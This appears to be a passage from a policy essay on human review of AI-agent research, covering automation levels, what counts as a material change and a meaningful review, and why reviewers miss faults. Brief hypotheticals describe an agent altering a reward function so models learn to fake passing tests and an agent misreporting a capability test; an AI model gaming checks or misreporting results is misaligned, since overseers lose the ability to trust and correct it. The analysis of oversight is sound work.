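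Jamieson and Skraaning's own evidence comes from simulators of nuclear control rooms. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four studies. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in only when something failed. The researchers looked for moments when operators had lost track of the plant and examined 17 probable cases, but did not find the expected decline in performance. The study is weak evidence about levels of automation because it did not include a less automated version for comparison.

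Another of the four is more relevant to measurement. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the classifications against the simulator's records, which showed how many automatic devices had acted and for how long, and how often people had taken over. They subtracted manual actions from automatic ones, compared durations, combined the two, and calculated separate scores for different devices. The scores disagreed with one another and with the experts' classifications, and the choice of formula could produce almost any classification. AI companies have similar records of what their agents do, and someone calculating a level of automation from an agent's commands and a researcher's interventions could run into the same problem.

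The other two studies varied how much a computer helped operators to follow written procedures. In one, more automation made routine work more efficient but did not affect workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. Its participants worked alone, and the presentation describes them inconsistently, once as mostly engineers and once as licensed operators. The final study used licensed crews and four degrees of automation. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report that situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They did not find the expected fall in workload or harm to performance after a failure.

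Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had tested a failure in the plant, not in the automation. A valve did not close, but the computer guiding the operators kept working, and a more automated guide could well make a stuck valve easier to deal with. They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which was based on operators' judgements of how important various readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off, and with eight crews in each condition it might have missed real effects. The operators' own ratings of how out of touch they felt with the work did fit the lumberjack effect.

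These differences could explain the conflicting results, but so could differences between participants. Students who have practised a task for a few hours may lose track of it in ways that licensed operators do not. Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they say its relevance to such work is an open question. Results from realistic settings also vary by measure. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues studied a complex control environment and found that participants reported less workload at higher levels of automation, even during disruptions, and that their performance varied least at the highest level.

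None of these studies closely matches the approval of AI research. When a reviewer reads a faulty recipe, the automation itself has failed, so the nuclear study with the stuck valve is a poor guide. But the meta-analysis measured how well people took over after the automation had broken down completely, and an agent that proposes a bad recipe may appear to be working perfectly. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (catlab, 2026), a post on a Clemson University blog, adds that generative AI automates all four of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's functions at once. The post leaves open whether the older effects persist, intensify or change when people without training use such systems for any task they like. A regulator could therefore cite the meta-analysis as a reason for caution about high levels of automation, but could not use it to calculate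 the level at which review stops working.

### What drivers do at each level

Stayton and Stilgoe criticise the driving levels for the gap between a car's design and its use. They found that developers call their cars "Level Four", meaning that the car needs no human help within certain limits, while a safety driver in the car remains responsible for it. They argue that a car that needs this driver to stay safe is at level 3 at most. The current standard keeps such a car at level 4, so the same car on the same journey can have two levels, one for what its makers intend and one for what it can safely do now.

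The label also leaves out the conditions in which a system operates. Stayton and Stilgoe compare Waymo's minivans, which drove on public roads in Arizona, with slow shuttles at London's Heathrow Airport, which ran on their own infrastructure. People called both "Level Four", though they had little else in common. Likewise, most scales could give the same level to an agent that may merge only small changes to the learning rate and an agent that may change any part of the training data.

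A system's design and label don't determine how drivers behave. At level 2, the driver must watch the road constantly. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that studies of partly automated driving have produced mixed results. Some found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on. Some found an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in ordinary driving. PAVE's *Safe Autonomy*, a proposal for simpler categories, attributes much of the public's confusion to the levels reflecting an engineer's view of the car instead of a driver's.

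SAE International's standard can be defended on the basis of its stated purposes, which include clarifying the driver's role and giving lawmakers and engineers a common language. It imposes no requirements on vehicles, and SAE never offered it as a record of behaviour. A regulator would be misusing a level by accepting it as evidence that a company's researchers had examined the changes they approved.

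### Permission without proof of control

Levels have survived these objections partly because they are convenient. Stayton and Stilgoe note that the ten-level scale Mica Endsley and David Kaber developed in the 1990s was an aid for thinking about how to divide tasks, not an argument for maximum automation. Kaber has defended levels as handy and as the best that human-factors researchers can currently offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a model with poor predictions is not very handy, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep it. Their case is strong in control-room design, where a wrong prediction could be dangerous.

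A rule about AI research can use levels more simply, to state what an agent has permission to do. For example, the rule "No agent may merge a change to a training recipe until a person approves it" limits that decision to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The rule does not depend on equal steps between levels or on any theory of how people behave. An inspector could check it by reading the settings of the company's code system and trying to merge a harmless change without approval. If the change went through, the company would be in breach.

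The same inspection would not measure the quality of the approvals. One researcher might rerun an experiment before approving a change and another might approve it within four seconds of receiving it, but both would be working at level 5. At a company with a one-day veto, which is level 6, a researcher might read every proposal within the hour and stop the bad ones. That researcher would exercise more control than the one who approves in four seconds, so a threshold based on levels would rank the two companies in the wrong order unless the regulator also measured what the reviewers did.

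## What counts as a material change and a meaningful review?

A regulator who wants to know what reviewers did could ask a company what share of its material changes get a meaningful review. The answer depends heavily on how "material" and "meaningful" are defined. If few changes count as material, or almost any approval counts as a meaningful review, the share will be high even if nobody reads the changes.

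Suppose a company makes *M* material changes in a month, people formally review *F* of them, and *R* of those reviews are meaningful. Coverage is *F* / *M*. The share of changes that get a meaningful review is *R* / *M*, which can't be higher than coverage and may be much lower.

### What to count

The number of lines changed is easy to count but a poor guide to a change's importance. Suppose agents submit 1,000 refactorings in a week, each reorganising 50 lines of code without altering what the code does. In the same week, an agent changes one line of a reward function, the part of a training program that scores a model's answers so that the model learns to give higher-scoring ones. The old line gave the model a point if the code it wrote passed a set of tests. The new line gives the point if the code reports that it passed, so the model could learn to write code that falsely reports passing.

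Colleagues review every refactoring, but nobody reviews the change to the reward function. Reviewers have covered 99.998 per cent of the lines and 99.9 per cent of the pull requests, but if the reward function change was the only material one, their coverage of material changes is zero.

Pull requests leave a record of who approved what, but an agent can submit the same project as two pull requests or two hundred, and some research produces none. For example, an agent might test whether a new model can help a novice break into computer networks, and wrongly report that it can't. If the company then relies on that report to release the model without extra safeguards, it has made a dangerous decision without anyone merging any code. Counting experiments would include this case, but it would also include hundreds of overnight runs that nobody uses, and leave out changes that involve no experiment,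 such as a new rule about who can copy a model.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes oral examinations of research staff, with the "contribution" as the unit of examination. A contribution is a meaningful piece of research work that changes an organisation's products or beliefs and for which a person or team is accountable. It may be a new training recipe, an added dataset, or an experiment and its conclusion. It is defined by its purpose and effect, not its size, and may take hundreds of pull requests or agent runs to complete.

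The table compares the four units on the cases above and on a series of twenty small changes to a data filter.

| Unit | Reward function | 1,000 refactorings | Twenty filter changes | Experiment without code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of code | 1 | 50,000 | At least 20 | 0 |
| Pull request | 1 | 1,000 | Up to 20 | 0 |
| Experiment | 0, unless someone tests it | 0 | 0 to 20 | 1 |
| Contribution | 1, or part of a larger one | 0 or 1 | 1, if they serve one purpose | 1 |

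The contribution is the best unit for these cases, but someone has to judge where one contribution ends and the next begins, because software can't do this reliably. Some contributions also aren't material changes. A redesigned billing page, for example, changes a company's products without affecting its models. A count of material changes can use contributions as its unit, but it needs a further test for which ones to include.

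### Which changes are material

Financial auditors have had to decide for decades which errors matter. Under international auditing standards, an error in a company's accounts is material if, alone or combined with other errors, it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions people make using those accounts. Auditors often start with a percentage threshold, such as 5 per cent of profit. In 1999, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned against relying on the percentage alone, because a small error can still matter, for example by turning a loss into a profit.

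US rules on medical devices apply a similar test to changes, including software changes. For many devices, the manufacturer must seek new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises manufacturers to compare the changed device with the last version the agency cleared, so that small updates don't add up to a significant change unnoticed.

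Both tests depend on what a change or error *could* do, which suits a review that takes place before anyone knows the result. For AI research, they suggest defining a change as material if it could alter what a model learns, how the company tests or secures it, or what the company believes about it. The effect must be large enough that someone deciding whether to train, use or release the model might decide differently.

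The one-line reward change is clearly material. A true refactoring is not, but the label "refactoring" is weak evidence of one, because an agent can change a program's behaviour by mistake while tidying it. For training code, the company could run a short training job before and after the change and check that the results match. If no such check is possible, the company should probably keep the change in the count.

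Inspecting a sample of the changes a company classed as immaterial would show how well it sorts them. Suppose a company reviews the one change it considers material and reports 100 per cent coverage. An inspector then examines 50 of its 1,000 unreviewed refactorings and finds that two alter what a model learns. That suggests about 40 of the 1,000 are material, though a sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate. On that estimate, the company reviewed about one in 41 material changes, or 2 per cent.

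The twenty filter changes show why small changes have to be added up. Suppose each removes 1 per cent of the remaining training data, and the company treats a loss of 5 per cent as material. No single change reaches that limit, but together they remove 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. If the company follows the FDA's approach and compares the data with the last version that someone meaningfully reviewed, the sixth change brings the loss to 5.9 per cent, which is over the limit. The six then count as one material change, and the reviewer has to consider their combined effect.

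The hacking experiment is material because of what the company concluded from it. Counting every run as a material change would give reviewers too much to review, so the count should instead cover decisions to rely on a result, such as citing it in a release decision or dropping a line of research because of it. This may miss cases where colleagues come to believe an agent's summary without anyone recording a decision. A company could catch more of these cases by requiring every document that supports a decision about a model to list the experiments it relies on.

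Somebody also has to apply the definition. An outside auditor sets the level of materiality for an audit, whereas a device manufacturer usually decides for itself whether a change needs new clearance and records its reasons. AI companies would probably start by deciding for themselves too, since outsiders see so little of their work. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how they use AI in high-stakes decisions, which would similarly require someone to judge which decisions to include.

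### What the law means by human involvement

Data-protection law has dealt with superficial review for years. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions about people that a machine makes alone, which gives organisations a reason to add a person who approves everything. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes European guidance that oversight must be more than "just a token gesture". Under that guidance, the reviewer needs the competence and authority to override the machine.

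The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, points out that human involvement can vary within a single process. A hiring manager may consider a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but reject another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. Code review could also vary, if a reviewer studies the changes that fail an automatic check but approves with a click those that pass. A company therefore has to judge individual reviews, or a sample of them, rather than describe its whole review process as meaningful and count every approval.

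Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defined the word precisely, but together they suggested that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and consider all relevant information instead of depending on its advice.

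Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives more detail. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which would not normally include a company's internal research agents, so it serves here only as a model. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system. Because these requirements cover only what people must be able to do, meeting them doesn't by itself show that anyone did those things in a particular case.

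Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, criticise Article 14(4) as a loose collection of items and propose four conditions instead. An overseer needs the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (including their attention), and intentions that fit the role. Each condition comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the risk.

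The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. This definition is hard to use for counting meaningful reviews, because an expert who spends a day reviewing a faultless change improves nothing, even though the review was clearly meaningful. It is easier to define a meaningful review by how the reviewer worked, and to measure separately how many faults reviewers catch.

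### Six conditions for a meaningful review

A reviewer of AI research needs knowledge, information, time, authority, independence and a real chance of rejecting a proposed change. All six are necessary. For example, an expert's knowledge doesn't make up for having no power to stop a change.

A reviewer needs to understand the kind of change being made. An engineer who knows the programming language but not how reward functions go wrong could read the altered line and see nothing odd. A reviewer should be able to explain what the change does, why the company wants it and how it might fail, but needn't fully explain why a large model behaves as it does, since nobody can. Several reviewers can share the work on a large contribution if each important part has at least one reviewer who understands it and someone considers how the parts fit together.

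Information means access to the evidence as well as the conclusion, such as the full list of runs behind a new recipe, including failed ones. Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14(4) mentions a system's output but not its input, which can matter just as much. For the hacking experiment, the reviewer would need to see the questions the agent asked the model, since a poorly worded question could make a capable model look harmless.

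No fixed review time would suit every change. The person who wrote a reward function might spot a fault in a changed line within two minutes, while someone else might need to train a small model to find it. It is easier to check the total time available for review. If reviewers have *H* hours a month in total and a proper check of a typical material change takes *t* hours, they can meaningfully review at most *H* / *t* changes. With 60 hours and four hours per check, the limit is 15. If the company makes 40 material changes that month, at most 37.5 per cent can get a meaningful review, however many approvals it records. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload per shift and assigning no other tasks during oversight.

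Reviewers lack authority when they have what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. In Poland, advisers at job centres could officially overrule an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so. The EDPS checklist includes a formal way to halt a whole system without risk of reprisal.

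A reviewer can have authority without a gate, for example a researcher who has one day to veto a change. A review after the merge might count as meaningful if the reviewer can reverse the change before a training run or a decision depends on it. Once a large run has used a faulty recipe for a week, acting on an objection could mean discarding that week's computing, and the reviewer may feel pressure to let the change stand.

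Independence is harder to judge when agents write the code. In their analysis of public software projects, Bodkin and colleagues count a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it. If an agent opens a pull request under its own account and the researcher who assigned the task approves it, a program applying this rule could count the pull request as reviewed. But Bodkin and colleagues hold the person who directed the work and accepted its results accountable for all of it. On that view, the researcher is checking their own project, which is useful but not independent review.

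A reviewer's interests matter as well as authorship. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager whose duties to hire the best candidates and to correct unfairness in the hiring software can conflict. The EDPS describes a study of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals, who tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A project leader who needs a result before the next training run faces similar pressure. Complete outsiders may know too little to review the work well, so a colleague from another team who doesn't report to the project leader is often a reasonable compromise.

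A change faces a real chance of rejection if the reviewer would have refused it had it contained a serious fault they could reasonably have found, and the company would have respected the refusal. A history of rejections can't prove this, because it is a claim about what would have happened. Some of the guidance in Green's survey nevertheless suggests treating decisions as automated if people agree with the machine too often. Green objects that people often make decisions worse when they override algorithms. A quota of rejections could also make decisions worse, since reviewers could meet it by refusing good changes.

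Finally, the reviewer has to use these powers. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to welfare recipients based on automated income matching. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could in theory override the system, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. If a reviewer could have examined a change but signed off without doing so, the signature belongs in *F*, not *R*.

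### Approval from an AI's summary

A large contribution may contain more code than any reviewer could read, and many people will then approve it after reading an AI-written summary. Some staff at AI companies already depend on models in this way. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who said that staff had no real choice but to ask one copy of the Astra model to read another's output. Another OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, said he barely looked at raw code any more.

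There is a reasonable case for counting such approvals. Executives approve projects from staff briefings, and few people would call every one of those decisions meaningless. A summary can also direct an expert to the one altered line among 50,000 and leave more time to examine it. Chan and colleagues list AI oversight tools as one way automation could help people supervise research. The EDPS checklist also recommends plain-language summaries.

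Whoever writes the summary decides what the reviewer sees. If the same model wrote the code and the summary, one misunderstanding could affect both, and the reviewer would see no mismatch between them. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS recommends a presumption of automation, under which the organisation treats the system as if it were deciding alone. Bodkin and colleagues go further and regard approval without comprehension as meaningless.

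A 2021 experiment described by the EDPS supports this concern. In it, 220 clinicians read short descriptions of patients and chose antidepressant treatments, sometimes with a machine's recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. Green cites other studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong advice. None of these studies tested summaries of AI research. Unlike the clinicians, a code reviewer can also run the program and see what happens, but a reviewer who reads only the summary gives up that advantage.

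An approval based only on an AI's summary should therefore not count as meaningful. A review that starts from a summary can count if the reviewer also examines original evidence they choose themselves and has a realistic way to discover if the summary is wrong. For the training recipe, that might mean opening the full list of runs, checking that none is missing from the summary and repeating one comparison. Under the EDPS checklist, decisions should similarly be traceable to their underlying grounds as well as summarised. Sterz and colleagues mention another safeguard, having people form their own view of a case before they see the machine's.

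The choice of which approvals count as meaningful reviews can change the result a great deal. Suppose people approve 36 of a company's 40 material changes in a month. The person who directed the work gave nine of the approvals, and 12 came from independent reviewers who read only an AI's summary. The other 15 meet all the conditions for a meaningful review. If only those 15 count, the share of changes that people reviewed falls from 90% to 37.5%.

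| Measure | Changes | Share of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 36 | 90% |
| Meaningful reviews, if summaries alone were enough | 27 | 67.5% |
| Meaningful reviews, if reviewers must check the evidence | 15 | 37.5% |

### When review protects the company

A company that published only the 90 per cent would make its research look better supervised than it was. Green argues that oversight rules have had a similar effect with government algorithms, reassuring the public about flawed systems without fixing them. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a court allowed judges to consider a defendant's risk-of-reoffending score when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because a score can't improve sentencing unless it can change sentences.

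Green doubts that a stricter definition would solve the problem, because most of the evidence in the article suggests that people oversee algorithms poorly even when they can disagree and have explanations. That evidence is a serious warning, but much of it concerns predictions about people that nobody can check when the decision is made, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Reviewers of research can often check a result by repeating the experiment. Sterz and colleagues also describe the findings on oversight as mixed and cite cases where people spotted a machine's errors. Still, meeting the six conditions doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch faults. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm, and a company that relies on human approval could face the same requirement.

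Poor review can also shift blame onto the reviewer. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, called this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, a person absorbs the blame for a system they couldn't understand or control, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they hadn't chosen the system.

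People without real control may not feel responsible either. In an experiment about overseeing a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash. The finding is about how overseers see themselves, so it doesn't show whom others would blame.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they had the power, knowledge and self-control to do so. If a company gives a reviewer five minutes for a change that takes four hours to check, approving it doesn't make the reviewer responsible for a fault they had no time to find. A company could record which condition was missing in each failed review. If most of the reviewers lacked time, whoever set the workload would be responsible, and disciplining the reviewers would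 not help.

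## Why do people miss errors when they review machines' work?

Reviewers with the time, knowledge and authority to reject a faulty change can still miss the fault. Psychologists have studied such misses since the 1940s, first among radar operators and later among pilots, radiologists and airport screeners. Researchers have now run similar experiments with programmers checking AI-written code. The misses have several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

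### Code that passes its checks

For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each and an agent that wrote the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a hidden fault that broke a requirement but passed the checks in the other two. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they moved on once the checks passed and they were satisfied.

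In one task, the agent wrote a function to add up a customer's charges, but the function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 per cent. The table shows how far they got.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
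|---|---|
| Received code with a hidden fault | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults without a targeted check, for a total of 28. Few of the misses happened because participants didn't check at all, since they relied on the automatic checks alone in only six tasks. In 23 tasks they checked in a general way, for example by asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five they produced evidence of the fault but misread it.

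In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, participants also rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company would therefore learn little by asking reviewers how sure they are. The time participants spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes where they did not, though they probably spent some of the extra time on repairs.

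Participants who rated themselves as more skilled also fixed more of the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but only seven people called themselves advanced. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success ranged from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the easiest, so none of these rates is a general detection rate. Expert reviewers at an AI company might do better than these participants on the same tasks, but their own work involves changes much larger than one function.

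### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the machine has not flagged. Complacency is a related failure in which people monitor a machine too little because it usually works.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had shown this in 1993 with a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system detected faults but sometimes missed one. After about 20 minutes, participants noticed far fewer of the missed faults if the system's reliability stayed constant than if it varied. When watching for faults was their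 only task, they did it well in both conditions. The 2010 review also found that both experts and beginners were susceptible to complacency and automation bias. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

A researcher who supervises several agents while writing a paper is in a similar position to the participants who had to steer. Protected time for review, which the EDPS checklist recommends, should therefore help. Another remedy is to hand the automated task back to the person from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* lists this among the well-understood ways to prevent complacency. In AI research, a reviewer could occasionally run the comparison behind a new training recipe instead of reading the agent's version. However, the evidence comes from monitoring tasks, and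 the benefit may not be as large in code review.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how starting from an AI's review affects human reviewers. The researchers planted issues ranging from duplicated code to wrong logic in small programs, and 29 developers carried out 72 reviews. For a third of these, the developers had no earlier review to start from. For another third, they started from one by ChatGPT (running GPT-4). For the rest, they started from one that listed every planted issue, which the researchers had written but presented as AI-generated. The developers could run the programs and their tests.

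| Starting point | Planted issues found | Average number of issues reported | Different lines commented on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% (median) | 7.7 | 484 |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% (median) | 11.8 | 371 |
| Complete review | Usually 100% | 9.6 | 407 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42 per cent of the planted issues on average. The developers who started from these reviews added little, finding 50 per cent in total. If they had searched as well as the developers who worked alone, and if people and ChatGPT missed issues independently, the total would have been about 1 − 0.50 × 0.58, or 71 per cent. It was lower because they concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had commented on. The extra issues in their reports were mostly minor, and they saved no significant amount of time, even when they started from the complete review.

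Today's models are much better than GPT-4 at finding faults, so reviewers who start from an AI's report would probably now end up closer to the complete review. But if they search only where the AI has pointed, they are unlikely to catch what it missed, and a company can't count the two reviews as independent checks. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own, which would keep the two searches separate, but they did not test this order.

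Accountability might also encourage people to check. Bodkin and colleagues expect their oral comprehension audits to have this side effect, and cite 1996 experiments by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in which students and commercial pilots performed simulated flight tasks with automated aids. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the aids checked them more often and made fewer errors. However, careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, and when the researchers imposed accountability on some of the pilots, it made no significant difference to performance. In a 2000 study of students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did find less automation bias when participants had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Naming a responsible reviewer may therefore achieve little unless the company holds that person accountable for accuracy, not just speed.

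Labels that identify AI-written code take less effort but are less promising. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of which was labelled as AI-generated. The reviewers looked at the labelled passages longer, by up to 60 per cent for more complex code, but their eye movements gave no sign that they read more thoroughly. The experiment did not measure how many faults they found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

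Professional reviewers sometimes spend extra time checking AI's work. In late 2024 Meta ran a randomised trial of a tool that wrote code to fix the problems reviewers had raised. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviewers spent 5.5 per cent longer looking at each change, because they felt responsible for checking the AI's fix as well as the author's code. Meta treated the extra time as a defect in the tool. It hid the fixes from reviewers unless they chose to open them, and the slowdown disappeared. The trial measured how long reviewers spent, so it is unclear whether their extra checking caught any errors.

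### Why a better AI can have a worse reviewer

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in a simulated airport baggage screening task. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible to it too. In North America, breast cancer screening finds only three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

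People who seldom find anything may get into the habit of answering "nothing there" and answer too quickly. Their minds also wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present either 10 or 50 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention.

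If the same thing happens when people review AI research, reviewers will become less reliable as the agents improve, because they will see fewer mistakes and so miss a larger share of them. For illustration only, the table applies the miss rates from the 2005 experiment to 1,000 changes.

| | Unreliable AI | Reliable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 500 | 10 |
| Share the reviewer misses | 7% | 30% |
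| Faults caught | 465 | 7 |
| Faults missed | 35 | 3 |

The better AI still leaves fewer faults overall. The share of changes that are faulty and get past the reviewer is *p* × *m*, where *p* is the share of changes that are faulty and *m* is the share of faults the reviewer misses. A more reliable AI increases this share only if *m* rises by a larger factor than *p* falls. Here *p* falls 50-fold and *m* rises about fourfold.

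The reviewer's value as a safeguard falls. A company that had measured a detection rate of 93 per cent with the old AI might assume that the same rate held for the new one. It would then expect the reviewer to miss 0.7 faults per 1,000 changes, when the actual number would be three. This underestimate matters most if the remaining faults are the most serious ones, which is possible because a fall in the number of faults doesn't imply that each is less harmful.

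The exact miss rates don't apply to code. Searching an image takes seconds, while reviewing a large change can take hours, and the reviewer can run tests. A long run of correct changes doesn't make a test less reliable, but it gives people less reason to write new ones.

Dissanayake and colleagues found weak evidence of this. When a hidden fault came straight after a fault that the checks had exposed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. The second group had only six people, so the difference is suggestive at best. Rarity also can't explain the experiment's overall miss rate, because participants missed many faults even though four of every six tasks contained a fault of some kind.

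Psychologists have had limited success in countering the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only attempt that helped people detect rare targets gave them bursts of searches in which targets were common and they received feedback. It also increased false alarms.

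Rewards can help as well. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets improved the detection of rare ones, although a target's frequency still influenced people more than its reward did. Another approach is to insert extra cases with known targets, like seeding defects among real pull requests. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, adding such cases did no better than having each image screened twice.

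False alarms may be acceptable in code review. A radiologist's false alarm can mean further tests for a healthy patient, but a programmer who suspects a fault can often check by running the code. Feedback is also easy to give. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and their success with hidden faults rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Practice may account for some of the rise, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap.

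### Declining attention over long watches

Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention while waiting for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report whenever its hand made a double jump. They missed about one in six double jumps in the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

The classic vigilance experiments are a poor guide to how reviewers perform, because reviewers can take a break and return to the same line. A person who looked away from Mackworth's dial at the wrong moment had no second chance to see the jump, whereas a pull request, like a mammogram, stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. Fatigue can still affect someone who reviews code all day, but it should be easier to manage.

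The experiments apply more directly to people who watch agents at work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only the finished output and need to supervise agents in real time. Real-time supervision makes sense because some actions are irreversible and others may leave no trace in the final code. But it would give people the kind of job in which attention fades. An agent may run hundreds of routine commands before one that matters, and the supervisor has to notice that one as it runs.

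Short shifts and regular breaks are the obvious precautions. A company can also require a permission prompt before risky actions, such as deleting data.

Automatic detection of lapses is less promising so far. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' gaze, heart activity and breathing. The heart and breathing measures did not distinguish tasks where people fixed the hidden fault from tasks where they missed it, and gaze was not a reliable indicator. Participants who fixed the fault spent more of the task not typing (62 per cent, against 43 per cent for those who missed it), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A supervisor who judged reviewers by how much they typed could therefore mistake careful work for idleness.

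### Alarm fatigue

Stopping an agent for approval too often can also lead to alarm fatigue, in which people who receive many unnecessary warnings gradually stop responding to them. Much of the evidence comes from hospital software that warns clinicians when a prescription may conflict with a patient's allergies or other drugs. The clinician can override the warning and prescribe the drug anyway.

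Doctors often override the alerts they get from computerized order-entry systems. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92 per cent of the 7,098 drug-interaction warnings issued to inpatient wards in 2020.

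Many of these overrides were sensible. Across the 23 studies, assessors judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of overrides appropriate. In Medina, doctors' two most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose "as recommended", so they may have followed the warning's advice even though they overrode it.

Yet clinicians can dismiss most of the warnings that matter even when most of their overrides are appropriate. In one study of dose warnings in the systematic review, clinicians overrode 93 per cent of warnings, and assessors considered 88.8 per cent of those overrides appropriate. For every 1,000 warnings, clinicians therefore overrode 930, about 104 of them wrongly. Even if all 70 of the warnings they heeded were justified, they overrode 104 of the 174 that mattered, or about 60 per cent.

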